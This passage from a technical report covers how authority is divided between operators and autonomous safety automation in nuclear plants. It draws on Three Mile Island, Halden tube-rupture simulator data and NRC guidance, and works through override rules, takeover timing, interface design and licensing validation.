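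Swedish plants restrict operators more. At one plant that Lackman and Söderlund visited, operators could not intervene in most automatic safety functions. They could intervene to some extent when the system isolated the reactor, but only if sensor readings met certain conditions. Swedish plants also follow a 30-minute rule, which requires automation to perform every action needed in the first 30 minutes of an incident. KSU explains that operators may act during that time but do not have to, so the rule relieves them of time pressure but does not prevent a mistaken override.

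### Five ways to divide authority

Designers can control how an action starts by requiring the operator's consent, by announcing the action and allowing a limited time to veto it, or by using operation by exception. They can also restrict how operators stop an action, by locking them out for a set time or by allowing an override only under stated conditions. A system can combine both kinds of rule.

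| Option | If the operator is wrong | If the operator is slow | If the operator is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before action | A correct action does not happen, or a wrong one does | The action happens late | The action never happens |
| Veto within a time window | A correct action does not happen, or a wrong one does | The veto comes too late | The action happens, right or wrong |
| Operation by exception | The operator stops a correct action or makes a bad critical decision | Critical decisions wait, and other actions continue | Other actions continue, but critical decisions are never made |
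| Lockout for a set time | The operator can't stop a correct action until the time is up | The action continues | The action continues, right or wrong |
| Override under stated conditions | The operator can't stop a correct action unless the conditions are met | The action continues | The action continues, right or wrong |

An automated system that needs the crew's **consent** does nothing if nobody answers, while one that gives the crew a **veto** goes ahead. Suppose the tank that supplies the injection pumps has ten minutes of water left, and the valves need two minutes to switch the pumps to the containment sump. The crew has at most eight minutes to decide. If nobody answers and the system needs consent, the pumps run out of water. If the crew has a veto instead, the system makes the switch, even if debris has blocked the sump and nobody has noticed.

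Designers could add a "wait" button so that an operator who is still checking doesn't have to choose between approving and refusing. The system would then wait until the last moment when the switch could still work. Pressing the button would also signal that someone was there.

**Operation by exception** has the same problem as operation by consent whenever the automation reaches a critical decision. Designers can reduce this problem by specifying what the automation will do if nobody answers. They have to specify this separately for each decision, because waiting is safe for some and dangerous for others.

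A lockout, which blocks operators from stopping an automatic action for a set time, prevents hasty mistakes but also justified stops. At Three Mile Island, a 20-minute lockout would have kept the injection pumps running at first. But the crew still had not closed off the leak two hours later, so they might have cut back the injection as soon as the lockout ended.

The NRC's *IE Circular No. 78-05, Inadvertent Safety Injection During Cooldown* (1978) describes the opposite problem at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey. Safety injection started when it was not needed and sent water at 61 °F (16 °C) into a circuit at 403 °F (206 °C), which thermally shocked the injection nozzles. Operators limited the injection to between 2 and 4½ minutes, so a 20-minute lockout would have made it last at least four times as long. The reactor's supplier had advised that the nozzles could withstand 50 such injections,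 but Salem was having an unexpectedly large number. According to the NRC, reviews of US plant reports up to October 1980 found a high rate of unnecessary safety injections.

Rules based on **stated conditions** let operators stop an automatic action once the plant no longer needs it, however long that takes. The NRC moved toward this approach within days of the Three Mile Island accident. *IE Bulletin No. 79-06* (April 11, 1979) called for operators to be told not to override safety systems "without careful review of plant conditions", but the Three Mile Island crew could have believed it had done such a review.

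Three days later, the NRC set specific conditions for Westinghouse plants. High-pressure injection that had started automatically because of low pressure had to continue until one of these was true:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps had been running for at least 20 minutes, with enough flow to keep the plant stable.
- High-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the coolant was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point throughout the main pipes.

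If operators stopped injection and could not maintain that temperature margin, they had to restart injection. They could stop it earlier if continuing would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel.

The margin is

m = T_boil(P) − T

where T is the temperature of the hottest coolant and T_boil(P) is its boiling point at pressure P. Suppose the coolant is at 280 °C. At a pressure of 110 kg/cm², water boils at about 317 °C, so the margin is 37 °C and operators may stop the pumps after 20 minutes. At 70 kg/cm², it boils at about 284 °C, so the margin is only 4 °C and the pumps have to keep running.

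At Three Mile Island, the coolant reached its boiling point five and a half minutes into the accident, so the crew could not have met the condition. The calculation does not use the pressurizer level, which misled the crew.

The NRC put these conditions into procedures, so operators could still physically stop the pumps. An autonomous system could enforce them in software, but a faulty sensor might then block a justified stop. Such a system would need a manual override that works without the computer, perhaps one that takes two people to operate.

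### When an override does more good than harm

Suppose the automation is wrong in a share q of emergencies. The crew stops it in a share d of those cases, but also stops it in a share f of the cases where it is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the ability to override reduces harm on average when

q × d > (1 − q) × f

Suppose the automation is wrong in 1% of emergencies, the crew catches 80% of its errors, and the crew mistakenly stops it in 2% of the other cases. In 10,000 emergencies, the crew would then stop the automation correctly 80 times and mistakenly 198 times. If the crew were allowed to stop it only under stated conditions, and these blocked 90% of the mistaken stops and 20% of the correct ones, the crew would stop it correctly 64 times and mistakenly about 20 times.

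These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an unrestricted override is harder to justify as automation becomes more reliable, and why a restriction can be worthwhile even if it sometimes blocks a justified stop. The restriction should be looser if letting a wrong automatic action continue does much more harm than stopping a correct one.

The accidents also suggest making it easier to start a safety function than to stop one. The crews at Forsmark and Vandellòs needed to restore power and cooling, while the Three Mile Island crew needed to be prevented from reducing the water supply. But starting a safety function can also do harm, as at Salem, so this can't be a universal rule.

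An override rule based on which direction is safer is harder to apply to a learned cooldown controller, because opening a steam valve further removes more heat but can also exceed the cooling limit. Designers would have to define the safer direction for each plant state and show it on the operators' display.

### Choosing an option for each procedure function

Choi and Kim (2026), in *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors*, divide a computerized procedure system into 22 functions and allocate them across six levels of automation. At levels 1 to 3, the system helps increasingly with information and decisions, but people perform every control action. At level 4, the system acts with an operator's consent. At level 5, it announces an action and performs it unless an operator rejects it in time. At level 6, it selects, carries out and ends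 procedures itself, while operators monitor it and may intervene.

Choi and Kim call level 5 "exception", but they describe a system that acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a time window. The NRC's operation by exception requires operator approval for critical decisions. If the operator doesn't respond, a critical action would therefore go ahead under Choi and Kim's definition but not under the NRC's. A license application would need to specify both the level and what happens when the operator doesn't respond.

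The table uses some of Choi and Kim's functions. The last column applies the lessons of the accidents to an emergency in a large plant and is not part of their framework.

| Function | Where Choi and Kim provide it in full | Possible arrangement in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a procedure's entry conditions are met | Levels 4–6 | Automatic, because the check itself changes nothing in the plant; the crew can reject the result |
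| Move to another procedure | Levels 3–6 | Consent, because a wrong choice affects every later step |
| Set points where the procedure must pause | Levels 4–6 | The crew sets them, and the automation waits there for consent |
| Operate equipment from the procedure | Levels 4–6 | Veto for switching to the sump; consent and stated conditions for stopping injection |
| Correct or override the system | Levels 1–5, and partly at level 6 | Easy for starting a safety function; stated conditions for stopping one |
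| Switch to paper procedures | All levels | Always available, without the system's approval |

Pause points let a crew require its approval before a step in an otherwise automatic sequence. For instance, an operator who doubts the sump's water level could set a pause before the pumps switch to the sump. The pause would need a deadline, or a distracted crew could leave the pumps without water.

An autonomous emergency system would belong at level 6, where Choi and Kim give operators only partial ability to correct and override the automation. Its designers would have to decide which corrections operators could still make.

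Choi and Kim suggest using less automation for emergency procedures than for normal operation, to preserve operators' authority and keep them involved. Waiting for operators' consent delays the response, but small reactors often have time for this. The passive cooling system in SMART, a South Korean design, can remove heat for 72 hours without operator action, so a ten-minute wait would matter little. In a large plant, the same wait could use up a third of the time before the injection tank is empty.

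As evidence, Choi and Kim cite the student experiment by Schreck and colleagues and read it as favoring consent. Its results, described earlier, were more mixed because students responded faster with operation by exception. Choi and Kim plan to test their own allocation in simulator experiments with operators.

### Whether people should always be able to take control

Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, expect AI to take on more responsibility in nuclear plants but argue that people should still be able to take control when necessary. Their reasons include the weaknesses of learned controllers discussed earlier, such as poor handling of unforeseen situations. General-purpose AI models can now handle a much wider range of new problems, but people would still need to be able to take control, because even a more capable AI could lose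 power or act on a false reading.

Mascherona and colleagues judged a highly automated system mainly by whether control could pass between people and the machine, in either direction, with acceptable risk. They examined cases in which an operator fails to take over from a faulty machine, or takes over unnecessarily without understanding the plant's state. They also examined cases in which the machine fails to take over from an inactive or incapacitated operator.

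The last case means that people cannot have final authority when nobody is able to use it. But the automation would need a reliable way to distinguish an incapacitated operator from one who was quietly thinking. Mascherona and colleagues assume that people will remain involved, so they identify what safe human control requires but do not show that human control makes a plant safer.

One objection to giving operators a right to intervene is that it can leave them with the blame but no real control. Suppose a system announces 12 actions in ten minutes and allows 30 seconds to veto each one, but an operator needs a full minute to check an action against the plant. The operator can't finish checking any action before the time to veto it runs out. If one of the actions causes an accident, the operator will still be on record as having allowed that action.

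More time would not help the operator if the display and the automation shared a faulty sensor. Vetoing an action is also of little use if the operator doesn't know what to do instead.

Derivan's defense of the Three Mile Island crew supports part of this objection, since operators can get the blame for decisions that their training encouraged. But that crew had control over the pumps and used it, so the accident is not an example of a formal veto that operators couldn't use in practice.

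The objection is strongest against vetoes that operators have no time to use, and it doesn't justify removing all human control. Salem's operators would have been worse off without a way to stop the unnecessary injection. Designers could reserve vetoes for actions that crews have time to check, and make clear that the plant's owner and the system's designers are responsible for the rest. If crews in a simulator rarely catch a wrong action in time to stop it, a safety analysis should not count the veto as protection.

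## How control passes to the operators, worked through for a tube rupture

The right to override an autonomous system is useful only if the crew has time to use it. To take over, operators have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act, all in the time available.

### The time needed and the time available

The probability that a takeover comes too late is

P(failure) = P(N + U + D + A > L − W)

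N, U, D and A are the times needed to notice, understand, decide and act. L is the time from the start of the fault until the plant suffers harm, and W is the part of L that passes before the crew can see any sign of trouble. Automation can lengthen W by compensating for the fault, and it can lengthen U by leaving the crew with an outdated picture of the plant. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method for estimating human error divides an action in much the same way, but adds coordination between teams, which takes time when, for example, someone outside the control room has to close a valve by hand.

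An NRC-supported study at the Halden Reactor Project measured some of these times for a ruptured steam generator tube. Fourteen crews of three licensed operators worked through two versions of the accident on a full-scope simulator in 2006. They had to find the leaking generator and isolate it by closing its steam and water lines. In the harder version, a steam line broke at almost the same time as the tube, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a tube rupture failed.

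| | Simpler version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| From starting the emergency procedure to entering the tube rupture procedure (average) | 7 min | almost 21 min |
| Isolating the generator (average) | 5 min | 6 min |
| From the start of the leak to isolation (median) | 15 min | about 26 min |
| Fastest and slowest crew | 10 and 21 min | 20 and 45 min |
| Crews that missed the target time | 1 of 14 (target 20 min) | 7 of 14 (target 25 min) |

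The harder version added about 14 minutes to the diagnosis but only one to the isolation. Better help with the diagnosis could therefore have saved much more time than faster controls would have.

These crews practiced tube ruptures twice a year and had been running the simulated plant themselves. Operators taking over from automation might need longer to understand the situation, though they might also have fewer other tasks. Ratings of team quality may also be a poor guide to a crew's speed. Huang, Siu and colleagues (1990) reviewed videotapes of tube rupture exercises and found that these ratings generally correlated poorly with the time crews took to perform key actions.

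The spread between crews matters as well as the average. In the simpler version, the 14 times average 15.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Suppose a plant allows 22 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 because leaks differ in size, and that both times follow a normal distribution. Then

P(failure) = Φ((15.5 − 22) / √(3.2² + 3²)) ≈ 0.07

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The averages suggest a comfortable margin of 6.5 minutes, yet the crew would be too late in about 7% of cases. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) makes the same point about analyses that use a single figure for the time a crew needs. The NRC has funded work on better ways to calculate this probability.

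### Changing who does what during an accident

Adaptive automation can shorten a takeover by keeping operators involved and changing the automation's share of the work as conditions change. The NRC published two reviews of it in 2020. In one, O'Hara and Higgins sort the triggers for such a change into types. The examples here apply these types to a tube rupture.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
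|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | The crew takes over isolation | Adds a task when the crew may already be busy |
| Event | A reactor trip silences minor alarms | Works only for events that designers foresaw |
| Plant state | A generator is nearly full of water | Depends on correct readings |
| Operator's performance | A required step is overdue | Help comes only after performance has dropped |
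| Operator's condition | Heart or brain signals suggest overload | Signals change quickly, and movement disturbs them |

A system can also combine triggers. When students moved a simulated robot arm, combining their own commands with performance triggers generally gave the best results, and they preferred the combination to either trigger alone. Between the two, they preferred their own commands, partly because unexpected changes triggered by performance sometimes confused them. In another experiment, students supervising uncrewed vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they commanded the changes themselves, but their workload rose.

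Adaptive automation usually improved performance in the studies that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed, but the evidence on awareness is mixed. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) had students watch for changes on a map with no automation, with constant automated help, or with help only when their performance fell below a set level. The students noticed changes best and reported the least workload with adaptive help. Their awareness scores were better than without automation, but not significantly different from those with constant help. Several other experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work, so they can't show whether the benefit came from adapting or from having automation at all.

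O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people detect automation failures. Participants in a flight simulation had automatic engine monitoring, but some periodically had to monitor the engines themselves. Those participants were afterwards about 66% better at detecting a failure of the automatic monitor. However, the handovers to manual monitoring followed a fixed schedule, and O'Hara and Higgins exclude scheduled changes from their definition of adaptive automation. The result is therefore better evidence for regular manual practice than for any of the triggers in the table.

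Most of this research used students and simple desktop simulations. O'Hara and Higgins found that operators of nuclear systems changed the level of automation themselves, and did not expect other triggers to become common soon. Électricité de France had built a prototype that let operators choose the level as they worked, but published no evaluation of it.

The main objections to automatic triggers are that an unexpected change can surprise the crew, interrupt its work and hurt its performance. In one experiment, switching between levels of automation hurt performance when people were already busy, which is when a workload trigger is most likely to act.

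Switching can also be unstable. If automation takes over a task whenever a workload score exceeds 70, successive scores of 69, 71, 68 and 72 would switch control of the task three times. Designers could require a score above 75 for 30 seconds before automation takes the task, and a score below 60 before it gives the task back. But the 30-second delay would also postpone help when the crew needs it.

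The most serious objection to using a workload trigger during a takeover is that it could return a task to the automation that caused the problem. Operators who are correcting an automation error will be busy and may fall behind on other tasks, and this could activate the trigger. Apparent overload should therefore not cause an autonomous emergency system to take back a function, but the system could offer to take over other work.

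The NRC's guidelines recommend warning operators of an automatic change in time to override it, identifying what triggered it, and confirming that it has happened. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, found that the guidelines do not cover how many arrangements operators can keep track of, how long each should last or where to set the thresholds. The guidelines also do not cover the controls for overriding an automatic change.

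Kang and Lee, in *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*, try to avoid the takeover problem by leaving final decisions with the operator throughout. Their system displays only the procedure tasks that apply at the moment and scores each critical safety function from 0 to 100. In a simulated loss-of-coolant accident, it reduced operation time compared with conventional procedures. But Kang and Lee assume that a separate AI module provides a reliable diagnosis, so operators would still have to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

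### When the automation should interrupt

Researchers use "etiquette" to mean rules about when and how automation should communicate with people. Too many messages add to operators' workload, while too few leave them without information they need. In one study that O'Hara and Higgins describe, letting people control the pace of prompts made the prompts less disruptive.

Another option is to sort messages by importance. Dorneich and colleagues tested this in a simulated platoon exercise, using heart and brain signals to estimate each participant's workload. When workload was high, only urgent messages came through the communications equipment, and the rest went to a computer as text. Participants did better on priority tasks but knew less about the lower-priority information. This trade-off is risky if the system misjudges a message's importance. During a tube rupture, it might classify a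 disagreement between two sensors as a maintenance matter even though the diagnosis depends on it.

Miller and Funk observed helicopter crews before designing a cockpit assistant. The crews spent about a third of their time discussing plans, responsibilities and what each person was doing. The assistant therefore displayed its estimate of the crew's current task, and the pilots could correct it. Eight pilots rated the assistant favorably and reported less workload, but did not rate their own performance higher. The researchers' rules for such systems include making errors very easy to correct and not repeating a mistake.

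When an interruption is necessary, the message should help the operator catch up quickly. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, by Porathe, proposes a display for people who monitor several ships and must suddenly respond to an alarm from one of them. It would show the situation, the system's plan, the ways to override it, a countdown, and the action the system will take if nobody answers. Porathe has not tested the idea with users and notes that, because the system chooses what to display based on its own diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis would fill the screen with irrelevant information and waste time.

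### A tube rupture with a misleading monitor

Suppose a plant has three steam generators, A, B and C, and a tube ruptures in B. At the same time, the radiation monitor on A's steam line sticks at a high reading. The coolant contains little radioactive material, so the reading on B's monitor rises only slightly. The autonomous system identifies A as the leaking generator and prepares to isolate it.

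That would shut down a healthy generator while B kept filling with water and releasing radioactive steam. If B overfilled, a relief valve might open or the steam line might break, which would release more radioactive material.

The system operates by exception and treats isolation as a critical decision. The deadline for completing isolation is 25 minutes after the rupture, which was the target in the harder version of the Halden scenario. The other times in this example are illustrative, and so is the false high reading, because the monitors at Halden failed to show radiation that was present.

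| Minute | What the screen shows | What the crew can do | Minutes left | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: detection | Reactor tripped; probable tube rupture; generator not confirmed | Acknowledge the message and begin checking | 23 | Noticing late |
| 5: diagnosis | A 70%, B 25%, other causes 5%, with evidence for and against each | Open the readings behind each diagnosis | 20 | Trusting a single answer |
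| 7: request | Options to isolate A or B; answer needed by minute 19; what happens otherwise | Approve either option, hold, or take over | 18 | Approving without checking |
| 9: challenge | A proposed test and the result each diagnosis predicts | Stop feedwater to A and B for two minutes | 16 | Watching passively |
| 12: partial takeover | Crew controls isolation; automation controls cooling; who controls each valve | Close B's valves | 13 | Overload and mode errors |
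| 17: correction | B isolated; A's monitor excluded; new diagnosis B 97% | Confirm or reverse the exclusion | 8 | Repeating the error |
| 20: return | Valve positions, next actions and who will control isolation | Return isolation to the automation or keep it | Deadline met | Confusion about who is in control |

**Detection.** The system reports a probable tube rupture at minute 2, before it has identified the affected steam generator. If it waited until it was ready to request approval, the crew would lose five minutes. The early report also lets operators look at the plant before they see the system's recommendation.

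**Diagnosis.** The only evidence for A is one radiation monitor. The water balance described earlier shows about 25 kg/s of unexplained flow into B and none into A. If designers had anticipated this combination of readings, they could have programmed the system to reject the monitor's reading. They can't anticipate every combination, so the balance should run separately from the neural network, and any disagreement between the two should appear with the request for approval.

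**Request.** A screen that showed only "Isolate A?" would make it easy to approve the wrong action. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students managing a simulated spacecraft's life support followed incorrect automated advice about half the time. In a similar experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated version of the system acted unless the student objected within 45 seconds. When the system failed to provide support, students who had used this version coped less well than those who had used one that only guided their search for faults.

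In the example, the system therefore shows both options on the screen with the evidence for each, and gives the crew 12 minutes to answer. This makes the error easier to spot, but an operator could still choose the option with the higher score without reading further.

**Challenge.** The operator sees that the water balance contradicts the diagnosis, presses "hold", and stops feedwater to both generators. Each still sends out 12 kg/s of steam. In two minutes, A loses 1,440 kg of water. B loses the same amount as steam but gains 3,000 kg through the broken tube, for a net gain of 1,560 kg. A falling level in A and a rising level in B would confirm that B is the leaking generator.

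The test is safe whichever generator is leaking, as long as both levels stay above 10%, which keeps the tubes covered. It also starts work the crew will have to do anyway. In Halden's simpler version, 12 of the 14 crews had stopped feedwater to the ruptured generator before they reached the tube rupture procedure.

**Partial takeover.** At minute 12, the crew takes over isolation and leaves cooling to the automation. Taking over everything would also mean controlling temperature, pressure and the water supply to the other two steam generators. When something unexpected happened in one uncrewed-vehicle study, students likewise controlled the affected functions by hand and gave more of the others to the automation. However, they did not handle the event significantly better than students who had only manual control.

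To isolate B, the crew closes its main steam valve and bypass valve, and the valve that supplies steam to a turbine-driven feedwater pump. The crew also checks that the main feedwater and drain lines are closed, and keeps auxiliary feedwater off while the level is above 10%. The Halden procedure also required the crew to check that the valve for releasing steam to the atmosphere would open only at 70.5 bar.

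That last valve shows why designers have to define a partial takeover in detail. The automatic cooldown removes heat through the same kind of valve on every generator. If the automation kept control of B's valve, it could open the valve and undo the isolation, so the crew has to take control of that valve while the automation keeps control of the ones on A and C. Designers can work out such divisions in advance and let the crew select one with a single command. O'Hara and Higgins compare this to a sports team calling a play that everyone already knows.

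**Correction and return.** The crew finishes isolating B at minute 17, assuming this takes the five minutes that Halden crews averaged in the simpler version. The operator then marks A's radiation monitor as faulty, and the system repeats its diagnosis without that monitor. This has to happen before the automation regains control of isolation, or it could act on the same false reading and try to isolate A again. The screen should also show that A no longer has a working steam-line monitor, because a later leak there would be harder to detect.

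At minute 20, the system lists the valve positions it has recorded and what it will do next. The operator compares the listed positions with the actual ones in the plant and returns control of isolation to the automation. The screen confirms the change and the operator announces it to the rest of the crew, because an operator might otherwise wrongly assume that the automation had taken control.

This run depends on a quick diagnosis. If the crew took 21 minutes, the average for Halden crews in the harder version, it would not start isolating B until about minute 23 and would finish after the deadline.

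### When the crew answers late

Suppose that a fault in the plant's power supply occupies the crew, and nobody answers the request at minute 7. The request first appears silently in a fixed place on the screen. An alarm sounds at minute 12, and a two-minute countdown begins at minute 17. At minute 19 the system has to act without an answer. Working the valves should take less than three minutes, which leaves about three more minutes in case a valve sticks.

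| What the system does by default | Effect on A (healthy) | Effect on B (ruptured) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates the generator with the highest score | Stops cooling the plant | Keeps filling and releasing radioactive steam |
| Keeps waiting | Keeps cooling the plant | Keeps filling and releasing radioactive steam |
| Isolates both A and B and cools with C | Stops cooling the plant for now | Stops sending steam to the rest of the plant |

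Isolating both suspected generators is the best default here because it does not require choosing the right one. The crew has already received a message, at minute 7, that this will happen. Operators may also accept it fairly readily because, according to O'Hara and Higgins, Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that people more easily accept automation that does what they have failed to do than automation that prevents them from acting.

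This default prolongs the leak. Water keeps flowing through the broken tube until the crew or the automation lowers the pressure in the primary circuit, which takes longer when cooling with one generator instead of two. If it took ten minutes longer and the leak stayed at 25 kg/s, B would receive another 15,000 kg of water. The designers would need to check that B had room for it.

The default also requires C to have feedwater, a working steam valve and no sign of a leak. If C could not cool the plant, the system would have to keep one of the suspected generators in use, because removing decay heat comes first. It should then choose A, where the water balance shows no leak, despite the radiation reading.

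If an operator returns to the screen at minute 20, while the valves are still closing, the display should show which have closed and which are still open. Stopping the sequence at an arbitrary point could leave a generator partly isolated, so the operator should be able to finish it or return to a defined earlier state.

The isolation is complete by minute 22 and also helps settle the diagnosis. With no feedwater entering and no steam leaving, A's water level should stay nearly constant while B gains about 3,000 kg of water in two minutes. The operator can then exclude A's faulty monitor and put A back into service. If nobody responds, the system should keep cooling with C and leave A closed, because reopening a suspected generator is another critical decision that needs approval.

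## How the interface is tested and licensed

In the tube rupture example, an operator notices within two minutes that the water balance contradicts the system's diagnosis. A company that wants a license for such a system has to show that real crews would notice too. The main evidence comes from crews working through accidents on a simulator of the finished control room.

### From a safety function to a simulator test

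US regulators review this work using the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). The third revision, from 2012, divides a human factors program into twelve elements. Designers work from the top down, breaking the plant's safety goals into functions and assigning each function to people, automation or both. They then work out which tasks people have to do and what each task requires before designing the displays, procedures and training. The table shows how the main steps apply to isolating a ruptured steam generator.

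| Step | Result for this example |
|---|---|
| Function allocation | The automation diagnoses the leak and prepares the isolation; the crew approves it |
| Task analysis | To decide, the crew needs the water balance, the radiation readings and the deadline |
| Important human actions | Rejecting a wrong diagnosis matters enough to include in the risk analysis |
| Interface, procedures and training | Designers build the request screen, and crews learn to use it |
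| Verification | Reviewers check the screen against the task analysis and the design guidelines |
| Integrated system validation | Crews handle the whole accident on a simulator |

Verification compares the design with written requirements. A missing control counts as a discrepancy, and so does a display that no task needs, because clutter can distract operators from the right one. Once designers have resolved the significant discrepancies, integrated system validation tests the hardware, software, procedures and crew together. The NRC expects the following:

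- The people running the test have never worked on the design, although they may work for the same company.
- The simulator reproduces the whole interface, including displays that the scenario doesn't use, the noise in the room and any delay before readings arrive.
- The participants resemble the operators who will run the plant. Instructors and engineers are not substitutes.
- The scenarios cover normal operation and accidents, with the smallest and largest planned crews.
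- The applicant specifies in advance which measures decide whether a crew passes each scenario.

In the harder Halden scenario, crews passed if they isolated the ruptured generator within 25 minutes. Other measures, such as workload, help explain why a crew failed.

This test comes so late that designers may find it hard to act on the results. In *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), a collection of workshop papers from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, the Spanish company Tecnatom warned that major corrections at this stage affect both cost and schedule, and recommended testing parts of the interface earlier. Designers of an autonomous system could show operators the request screen long before the controller was ready, with an instructor standing in for the automation.

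### Tests for an autonomous system

An autonomous emergency system also needs tests of the failures described in earlier sections. A test program could include these:

| Test | What happens | The crew passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | The controller stops adjusting a valve, with no alarm | Notices before the plant leaves its limits |
| Plausible wrong diagnosis | A stuck radiation monitor points to the wrong generator | Rejects the diagnosis before the deadline |
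| Late handover | The automation gives up eight minutes before the injection tank is empty | Switches the pumps to the sump in time |
| Long quiet period | A fault follows 90 minutes of smooth cooling | Meets the same time limit as for an early fault |
| No failure | The automation handles the accident correctly | Lets it continue |

The last test is necessary because a crew that took over every time could pass all the others. Runs without a failure also keep crews from expecting one, but they take a lot of simulator time. If eight crews each do ten 90-minute runs, and the automation fails in two of each crew's ten, the program takes 120 simulator hours and produces 16 failures. Only the first failure for each crew is a real surprise.

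Finding suitable participants is harder because nobody has yet spent years supervising an autonomous emergency system. Today's licensed operators learned by controlling plants themselves, so they may be better at taking over than the operators who replace them. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) shares Bainbridge's worry that the next generation of operators may only ever have monitored plants. Designers could test operators who have had no simulator practice for several months, but this would not reproduce the effects of a career of monitoring.

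The simulator also has to run the same trained network as the plant. If engineers retrain the network after the test, the crews will have validated a controller that the plant no longer uses. *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants* (Han and Kim, 2026) notes that an AI system's performance may change over time, so plants may need to keep checking whether the validation results still hold.

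Each way of measuring the crew's performance has a weakness:

| What to measure | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Freeze the simulator and ask questions | Interrupts the work and may prompt operators to look at something they had missed |
| Awareness | Ask questions after the run | Operators have the benefit of hindsight |
| Workload | Operators' ratings | May be lower than physical signs suggest, and can average out a short overload |
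| Workload | Heart or brain signals | Movement disturbs them, and they don't identify the task responsible |
| Trust | Questionnaire | No score corresponds to the right amount of trust |
| Trust | How often crews accept correct and incorrect advice | Requires many incorrect cases, which make crews suspicious |
| Takeover | Time from the fault to an effective action | Doesn't show whether the crew was slow to notice or slow to decide |
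| Takeover | Whether the plant stayed within limits | A crew can succeed by luck or because the plant was forgiving |

The two takeover measures are the best basis for passing or failing a crew, because they concern what happens to the plant. Tecnatom's observers log who did what, when, and with which information, to find out how the crew spent its time. This works well for crews who are operating equipment, but observers cannot log that an operator has noticed a problem until the operator speaks or acts.

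### Estimating how often crews fail

A simulator test shows whether a few crews succeeded. For a plant's risk analysis, engineers also need the probability that a crew will fail, which they estimate through human reliability analysis. In outline, an analyst does the following:

1. Defines an action the plant needs and what would count as failing to do it.
2. Divides the action into noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating with others.
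3. Rates the conditions that affect each part, such as time pressure or a confusing display.
4. Converts the ratings into a probability of error and combines it with the probability of running out of time.
5. Enters the result in the plant's risk analysis.

In the earlier tube rupture calculation, a crew had a 7% chance of acting too late. If it also had a 2% chance of doing the wrong thing, and the two were independent, its total chance of failure would be 1 − 0.93 × 0.98, or about 9%.

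Much of this depends on expert judgment. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, experts largely decide which failures to analyze and how to rate the conditions. It also describes the data behind the five parts of an action as sparse.

The available data are even less applicable to operators who supervise automation. The Halden times come from crews who had been running the simulated plant themselves. Analysts have even less evidence on how quickly a crew notices an automatic controller's error after an hour with nothing to do.

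The automation and the crew may also err for the same reason. Suppose crews miss 10% of the automation's errors when the sensor readings are correct, but 80% when a faulty sensor has misled both the automation and the crew. If half the automation's errors come from faulty sensors, crews miss 45% overall. An analyst who used the 10% figure would underestimate the chance of a missed error by a factor of 4.5.

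Bye argues that the methods can still work because most modern ones start from the person's role, which matters more than whether the machine uses AI. That's a reasonable defense of the questions analysts ask, but the numbers are still missing.

Xiao and colleagues try to replace some of the judgment with recorded behavior. Their software logs operators' clicks, cursor movements, errors and times on a simulator and maps them onto a model of the interface. It flags the procedure steps where people often make mistakes or take unusually long. It also measures features that could cause confusion, such as how many controls on a screen have names similar to the one the operator needs. This could improve the estimates for operators who work through a procedure, but the logs could miss a supervisor's failure to notice a wrong diagnosis, because the supervisor may not click on anything.

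Other researchers have modeled the timing of tasks in autonomous plants or, like Kim and Kim, studied how interface quality affects error. The NRC wants applicants to check their assumptions about important human actions during validation, but a small test can reveal only large errors in those assumptions. Using the formula applied earlier to automation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% if all eight crews in a test succeed.

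### What the regulators' guidance covers

Despite the gaps described earlier, Higgins and colleagues found the NRC's guidance on adaptive automation sufficient for reviewing how operators monitor such a system and detect its failures, and for validation in general. But the guidance gave reviewers little help in judging whether a designer should have chosen adaptive automation.

The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), issued in March, repeats these findings and calls the guidance on automation incomplete. It has nothing specific to fully automated systems, so reviewers have to use the general advice, which is to consider whether operators can stay aware of the situation, avoid mode errors and calibrate their trust, and how they would manage degraded automation. The document lets reviewers concentrate on what is most important for safety or most uncertain,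 which for an autonomous emergency system would include the takeover.

An earlier study for the NRC, *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), proposed an order for making these decisions for microreactors, which produce less than 10 megawatts of heat. Designers first define the concept of operations (who and what will run the plant, and how), then the system's architecture, how people will intervene and control it, the level of automation, and finally the interface. This order keeps designers from automating everything they can and then looking for something for the operators to do. Fleming and colleagues expect passive safety features to make human and automated actions a secondary check in many microreactors. They don't recommend staffing numbers or specific human tasks.

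The IAEA's international guide, SSG-51, covers much the same sequence as NUREG-0711. It recommends documenting any overlap between people and automation, such as operators supervising an automatic system, and analyzing how operators should respond when the control system or the interface fails. SSG-51 describes operation by exception as automatic except in predefined situations that need manual control, whereas the NRC's version needs only the operators' approval for critical decisions. A designer following both documents would have to specify whether each exception requires operators to give approval or take full control.

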